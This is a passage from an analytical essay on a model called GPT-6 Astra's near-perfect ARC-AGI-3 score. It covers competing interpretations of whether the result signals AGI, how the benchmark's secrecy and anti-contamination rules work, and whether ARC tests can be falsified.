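Someone could test this directly by changing a coordinate in a note and seeing whether Astra clicks in the wrong place. ARC Prize does not report trying that, and it chose which examples to publish. The notes also come from the harness in which Astra scored 62.7%. In the runs that reached 99.9%, much of the information passed through a reasoning state that outsiders cannot read, so there is less evidence about how Astra worked in those runs.

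Astra's action counts also support ARC Prize's conclusion. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A system that tried moves blindly could not do this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes cases in which an earlier model beat a level but failed to learn from its success how the game worked.

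Solving a game in few actions does not prove efficient learning in Chollet's sense, however. The score does not account for what a system knew in advance, so a model that had practised on a million similar games could do just as well. ARC Prize relies on the secrecy and novelty of its private games to rule this out, and its analysis of Astra does not estimate how much similar practice the model had. The score also leaves out computation. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses.

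### Four readings of a near-perfect score

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought Astra might mark the arrival of AGI. He told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had achieved AGI, but left users to decide whether this model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Chollet was impressed, but he did not agree. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, he guessed that a leading model would take about a year to saturate it, depending on how much developers targeted it. Astra took about half that time. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that he had also said in advance that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize kept to this, calling Astra a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite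 goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI model now builds them. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. He was disappointed that OpenAI had disclosed so little about how the system works. He published these comments on the day of the release and called them very tentative.

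In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, a research organisation, objects that neither Brockman nor Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had said that AGI had arrived, gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The paper adds that OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model. Astra only helped to formalise and check the proof, so the discovery is evidence about OpenAI's systems as a group.

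These readings differ more about the meaning of AGI than about Astra. Brockman could accept everything in Marcus's post and still think the term fits. But other test results favour the cautious side. According to TNW, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same score as the model it replaced. If ARC-AGI-3 measured an ability that matters for most intellectual work, a jump from 7.8% to 62.7% should have raised the index score. The index may mainly measure knowledge and practised skills, which efficient learning would not improve much, but then someone still has to identify the kind of work that it does improve.

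### What secrecy costs

A fully open ARC-AGI-3 would soon be useless as a test, because developers could train on every game. ARC Prize therefore requires companies to agree not to retain the semi-private games, and it releases a new version of the test roughly once a year. It can also delete the results of anyone who targets the test and ban them from future testing. It normally tests only commercial models that earn more than $10 million a month, because it assumes that a company with so many customers has good reason not to specialise in puzzles.

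Each of these protections requires outsiders to trust somebody. A critic can download the testing code, watch replays and play the public games, but cannot check whether a semi-private game is fair or repeat an official run. ARC Prize cannot know whether a company targeted the test without knowing what the company trained on, which is usually secret. The Gemini slip was a lucky clue that a more careful developer would not leave.

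Outsiders cannot settle, for example, whether the public games are easier or harder than the private ones. In April the technical report called the public games "materially easier", but the current policy states that they are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games, 13.3% against 7.8%, which fits the April description. The policy uses this difference as a basis for accepting or rejecting scores from outside teams. Another rule caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet all 12 of Astra's listed runs cost more.

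ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a narrowing gap can mean the hidden games have leaked. This works while scores are mid-range, but once a model scores 98% or more on both sets, the gap can be at most two percentage points whether or not anything has leaked.

As a partial remedy, ARC Prize set up an independent academic panel when it announced that five AI companies were sponsoring the new test. The panel, which includes Melanie Mitchell, reviews the methods but not each result. The foundation also promises sponsors no special access to hidden games. It could go further by publishing the semi-private games once it retires them. Outsiders could then check old scores and difficulty claims, though only after press attention had faded, and developers would gain more training material.

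### Falsification or a moving standard

Every time AI systems have come close to solving an ARC test, a harder one has followed. The technical report calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target". A critic may suspect that no result could satisfy the designers.

ARC Prize has a logical defence, because it treats success on its games as something any AGI should manage but not as enough to make a system an AGI. Passing therefore removes only one reason to doubt that a system is an AGI. ARC Prize took this position before Astra succeeded, saying at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI.

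ARC Prize's record of predictions is mixed. Chollet was right that o3 would struggle with ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize was wrong to expect that models would keep needing many more actions than people even when they solved a game, and it admitted this. But it had also used that gap as evidence that we do not yet have AGI. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which presents data on 458 participants, makes that claim and adds, "This dataset is the receipt." Astra has since closed the gap on ARC Prize's own measure of action efficiency, so the claim now needs different evidence.

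The opposite claim, that current AI is not general, should be open to refutation too. Under Chollet's 2024 criterion, the claim would be refuted if nobody could devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. But a failed search wouldn't settle the matter, because designers may simply have run out of ideas and can always try again. When they do find such tasks, the low scores at launch are partly a result of selection, because the designers were looking for tasks that are hard for AI. One could also collect tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people, and nobody would conclude that people lack general intelligence.

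At the end of 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten varied tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Because they fixed the list in advance, they cannot be accused of changing the requirements after seeing Astra. But the list was public, so developers have had two years to target those tasks.

The best compromise is probably to keep replacing the games but keep the rule for interpreting the scores fixed. Before each launch, ARC Prize could state which harness counts, what score would change its mind, and on what question. It did some of this with ARC-AGI-3, but it changed the baseline within weeks and started reporting a second harness within six months. Both changes were reasonable, but they also made high scores easier to get.

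The next version may need to replace the rule that ordinary people must be able to solve every ARC test without training. Because of that rule, a model's failure pointed to something that people have and the model lacks. ARC Prize is now considering how to test *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that improves its own abilities, and open-ended innovation. Very few people could pass a test of original invention on a visit to a test centre, and nobody can redesign their own brain, so a model that failed such a test might still learn as well as a person does.
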